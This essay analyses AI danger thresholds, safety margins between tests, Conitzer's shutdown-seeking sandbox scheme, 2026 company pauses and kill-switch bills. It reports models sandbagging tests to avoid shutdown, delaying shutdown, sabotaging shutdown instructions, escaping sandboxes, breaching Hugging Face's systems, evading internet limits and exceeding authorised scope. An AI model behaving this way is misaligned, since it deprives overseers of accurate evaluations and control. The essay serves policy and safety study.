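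People can decide whether to halt training or withhold a release because they have weeks rather than seconds. But by the time the test results arrive, the developer has already spent a great deal on the model, and its rivals may be about to release theirs. Agreeing on the threshold in advance means that nobody has to decide what counts as dangerous when they already have a model they want to sell.

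### Compute, capability and risk

The easiest quantity to measure is *compute*, the computing power used to train a model. The developer knows it roughly before training starts, and the model can't influence it. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, uses compute to define the systems it covers, which are those whose development would cost more than $100 million at current cloud-computing prices.

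Compute is a poor guide to danger, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A threshold in dollars also loosens as prices fall. If the price of computing halves and better methods double what each unit achieves, a system just under the bill's threshold will be as capable as one that would cost $400 million today. The threshold therefore errs on the unsafe side, although the bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, which could correct this.

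A capability threshold is tied more directly to danger than a compute threshold is, so it can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss and exempt a large one that isn't dangerous. But developers can test a model only after at least partly training it, and only for the dangers they have thought of.

A risk threshold limits the estimated chance of harm, for example to one in 10,000 a year for an attack that does more than $100 million of damage. This is closest to what people care about, and it accounts for safeguards, since a model is less risky if only a few vetted customers can use it. The chance is hard to estimate, because nobody has records of such attacks that could distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 100. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability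 thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test.

### The margin between tests

A gateway can count every change an agent makes, but a developer may test a model only every few months. The model can become more capable between tests, and each test can understate what it can already do. The warning level has to allow for both:

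warning level ≤ danger level − growth before the next usable result − possible understatement

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on a set of hacking tasks (the numbers are invented). Its experts judge that a model with a true score of 80 could break into a well-defended network by itself. Scores rise by at most 4 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs another month to evaluate the results, while training continues. Four months can therefore pass between one test and the moment the developer can act on the next, which allows 16 points of growth. The tests may also understate the model's ability by up to 10 points, because the testers may not have found the best instructions or tools for it. The warning level is then

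80 − 16 − 10 = 54.

A model that scores 53 might really be at 63, and four months later it could be at 79, just below the danger level. Growth and understatement both push the true score above the measured one, so the developer has to subtract each in full from the danger level rather than combine them with the square-root method for random errors.

| Time between tests | Warning level if scores rise 4 points a month | Warning level if scores rise 8 points a month |
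|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 62 | 54 |
| 3 months | 54 | 38 |
| 6 months | 42 | 14 |
| 12 months | 18 | None |

If tests are yearly and growth is at the faster rate, even a model that scores zero could become dangerous before the developer can act on the next result.

The margin may make the developer pause training too early. If the tests don't understate the model's abilities, a model that scores 54 is at least six and a half months from the danger level. The developer can reduce this risk by starting monthly tests when a model reaches 54 and pausing training only if the score reaches 62. Better testing also helps, since halving the possible understatement raises both thresholds by 5 points.

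The danger level is the least certain number in the calculation. Unlike a risk score, a capability level can refer to something a model does, such as completing a realistic attack without help, but experts still have to judge how much harm would follow. If the true danger level is 70, a warning level of 54 is 10 points too high.

Anthropic set a safety margin in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The policy required tests at every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. It aimed for the tests to trigger while the danger level was still a sixfold increase away. Effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, which left a factor of 1.5 to cover training that continued during the tests and any understatement in their results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues,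 2025) recommends that thresholds in general include adequate safety margins, because both the risk estimates and the effect of the safeguards are uncertain. A developer should therefore act well before the risk becomes intolerable.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

A model may also deliberately understate its ability. If it has goals that it can't pursue after a shutdown, and it expects a high score to lead to one, it has a reason to do badly on the test. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines reversing this incentive by making shutdown the AI's primary goal. The AI would turn to its secondary goal, doing useful work, only if it couldn't get itself shut down.

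The developer would run the AI inside two nested *sandboxes*, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability approaching a dangerous level is enough to escape it. Just outside the inner sandbox is a simple button that shuts the AI down, so the difficulty of escaping serves as the threshold for shutdown. If the developer is worried about unrestricted internet access, it can set up a public website that triggers the shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. If it is worried about manipulation, it can provide puzzles about other people's beliefs and intentions, but solving them has to be easier than manipulating a real person.

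Conitzer describes an AI by its *capabilities vector*, a list of how good it is at each relevant skill. The informal theorem says that developers will never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. For every dangerous vector c, there has to be a vector a, lower than c in every skill, such that:

- any AI with the abilities in a, or greater ones, can get out of the inner sandbox;
- the developers at some point try an AI whose abilities, b, are between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one;
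- that AI immediately gets out and presses the button;
- the developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The proof is by contradiction. If someone had created an AI with the abilities in c, they would already have tried the weaker one. That AI would have pressed the button, and they would have stopped there. The logic is sound, so the theorem holds if its assumptions do. Conitzer calls those assumptions strong, and presents the theorem mainly to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof.

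The skill levels needed to escape, a, must be lower than the dangerous levels in every skill, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose an AI is dangerous with a score of 85 in hacking and only 20 in persuasion. It could never solve an escape puzzle that requires 40 in persuasion, however well it can hack. The developer therefore needs an escape route for each kind of danger, including the kinds nobody has anticipated.

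A sudden jump in capability breaks the argument. Suppose that, for a single skill, the inner sandbox opens at 60 and an AI is dangerous at 80. If the developer trains models at 50, 65 and then 85, the model at 65 presses the button and the developer never builds the model at 85. If training goes straight from 50 to 85, no intermediate model gives a warning. The model at 85 might still press the button, but the theorem no longer applies, because a dangerous AI already exists and its safety depends entirely on whether it pursues the goal as intended.

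To rule this out, the gap between the two levels has to be at least as large as the biggest possible jump from one tested model to the next, which is again the allowance for growth between tests. The scheme could remove much of the allowance for understatement, but only if the shutdown goal works, so that the AI wants to show that it can get out. Testing saved copies of a model at several points during training would break a large jump into smaller ones. One of these could still be too large, because an ability may appear abruptly or only after the developer connects the model to new tools.

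The AI may also fail to pursue the goal as written. Conitzer gives the example of a language model told earlier to complete every objective it receives. It might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task as well as possible, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way. People may also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which amounts to raising a threshold because the alarm keeps going off.

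The AI could also stop at an inconvenient time, if it finds a way out after years of useful work, when people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers escape routes that an AI finds either immediately or never. Conitzer argues for the scheme without testing it in an experiment, and recommends it only as an addition to other safeguards.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra*. If a developer tested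 every six months and took a month to evaluate the results, its models could have gone from High to Critical before it could act on a second test.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Under a "cannot rule out" standard, uncertainty about whether a model is safe is enough to require action. In the worked example, the developer would act at a score of 70, because a model that scores 70 might really be at 80.

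But the standard doesn't by itself account for growth. A model that scores 69 passes, although its true score could be 79 today and 95 by the time the developer can act on the next test. To cover this, the developer would have to rule out the model becoming dangerous before then, which brings the warning level back to 54.

OpenAI announced pauses in response to an incident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and a hold on the largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but restricted its full cybersecurity abilities to a small group. The Critical level therefore led the company to restrict the release rather than withhold the model altogether.

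In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the company acted after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it gave no number that an outsider could check. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision is closer to the triggers described here, because a test result prevented a release.

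Anthropic had weakened its rule several months before these incidents. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

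A reasonable argument for this change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, someone less careful will build the dangerous capability anyway. But the rule now requires a pause only if the developer also has a significant lead, which has nothing to do with the model. No company has such a lead in a close race, so if every company adopted the same rule, none would have to pause, whatever their test results. Developers also have the least time to add safeguards during a race.

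A company can still pause without having committed to do so. In August Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). However, nobody outside the company can predict when a voluntary pause will happen or insist on one.

### Who could order a shutdown

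A law could bind every developer at once, so none would have to fear being the only one to stop. But most of the 2026 proposals are about shutting down a model that is already running.

| Proposal | Who orders the stop | On what finding | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, for one type of incident only |
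| Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Left to the company | None reported |
| California's order of 18 September | Nobody yet | None; it asks for recommendations | None |
| California's November recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | None reported |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal.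 The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill's list of actions includes ending users' access and shutting a system down, but does not mention training. The bill also covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing, so it may fall outside the bill unless officials treat it as part of an existing product.

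The bill might not have covered the event that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The Secretary could argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applies. A clearer rule would count any incident whose effects reach a system outside the test.

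Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, a week after the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track his version, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, which could eventually supply some of the missing detail.

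California's order asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. It did not itself require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that one question was whether the state's definition of critical safety incidents should include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar idea, SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

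The recommendations would let officials act on evidence of a threat before any incident occurs. The federal bill requires a covered incident first, although some covered incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, need not have done any harm. A California order would take effect immediately, but UA.News reports that the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The state would step in only when the developer could not or would not contain the system itself.

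The recommendations would also require independent testing from training onwards and let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Capping that amount would set a compute threshold and directly limit the growth between tests.

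None of these proposals had become law by 26 November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In California, Governor Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Federal law could still limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, would stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, though one sponsor has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections.

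### Disruption and vague criteria

A government order to shut down a widely used model would stop far more than one agent. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight, and that a kill switch could do economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Smaller businesses are especially exposed because many of them depend on the same few models. Anews reports that Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's bill, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

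The AI Kill Switch Act addresses some of this. Its cost and revenue tests exclude most medical software companies, though not the large models their products may run on. Any order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The rules could also require companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That would greatly reduce the harm from a false alarm, unless the earlier version has the same fault. Without a backup, a mistaken order could keep a service offline for five days before the Secretary had to answer an appeal.

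Feldgoise and colleagues point out that some incidents, such as an agent escaping without its operator noticing, may justify a broad stop despite the disruption. Even a broad order might not reach every system. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point observes that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a strong objection to relying on the switch in every emergency, but a weaker one to having a switch at all, because many of the most capable models run on their developers' own servers or on rented ones.

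Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and thinks it is more likely to misuse the power. He also told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that he worries about "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the official standard requires instead of competing to be safer. There is some evidence that companies, at least those that use AI, don't do enough without a standard. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. But Kiteworks sells security software, and the survey doesn't cover the developers the bill targets, so it is only a partial answer to Thierer.

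I think the criticism of vague criteria is the hardest to answer, because a vague criterion can cause both false alarms and misses. The bill counts it as a loss of control if a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this includes a records agent that obeys an instruction planted in a customer's message. If that happened in one run in 10,000, a provider handling 10 million runs a day would have to report 1,000 covered incidents every day. Officials would have to ignore nearly all of them and could overlook a serious one.

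A precise number in law may be out of date within a year, and it gives companies a target to aim just below. One compromise is to follow nuclear regulation, in which the NRC requires each plant to justify its own setpoint with error estimates of a stated quality, rather than giving every plant the same one. An AI law could likewise require developers to name the danger level, the time between tests and the allowance for understatement, and to pause if they reach the warning level calculated from these figures. Officials could then check the calculation and challenge any of the figures, and the law wouldn't need to set a threshold for every model.
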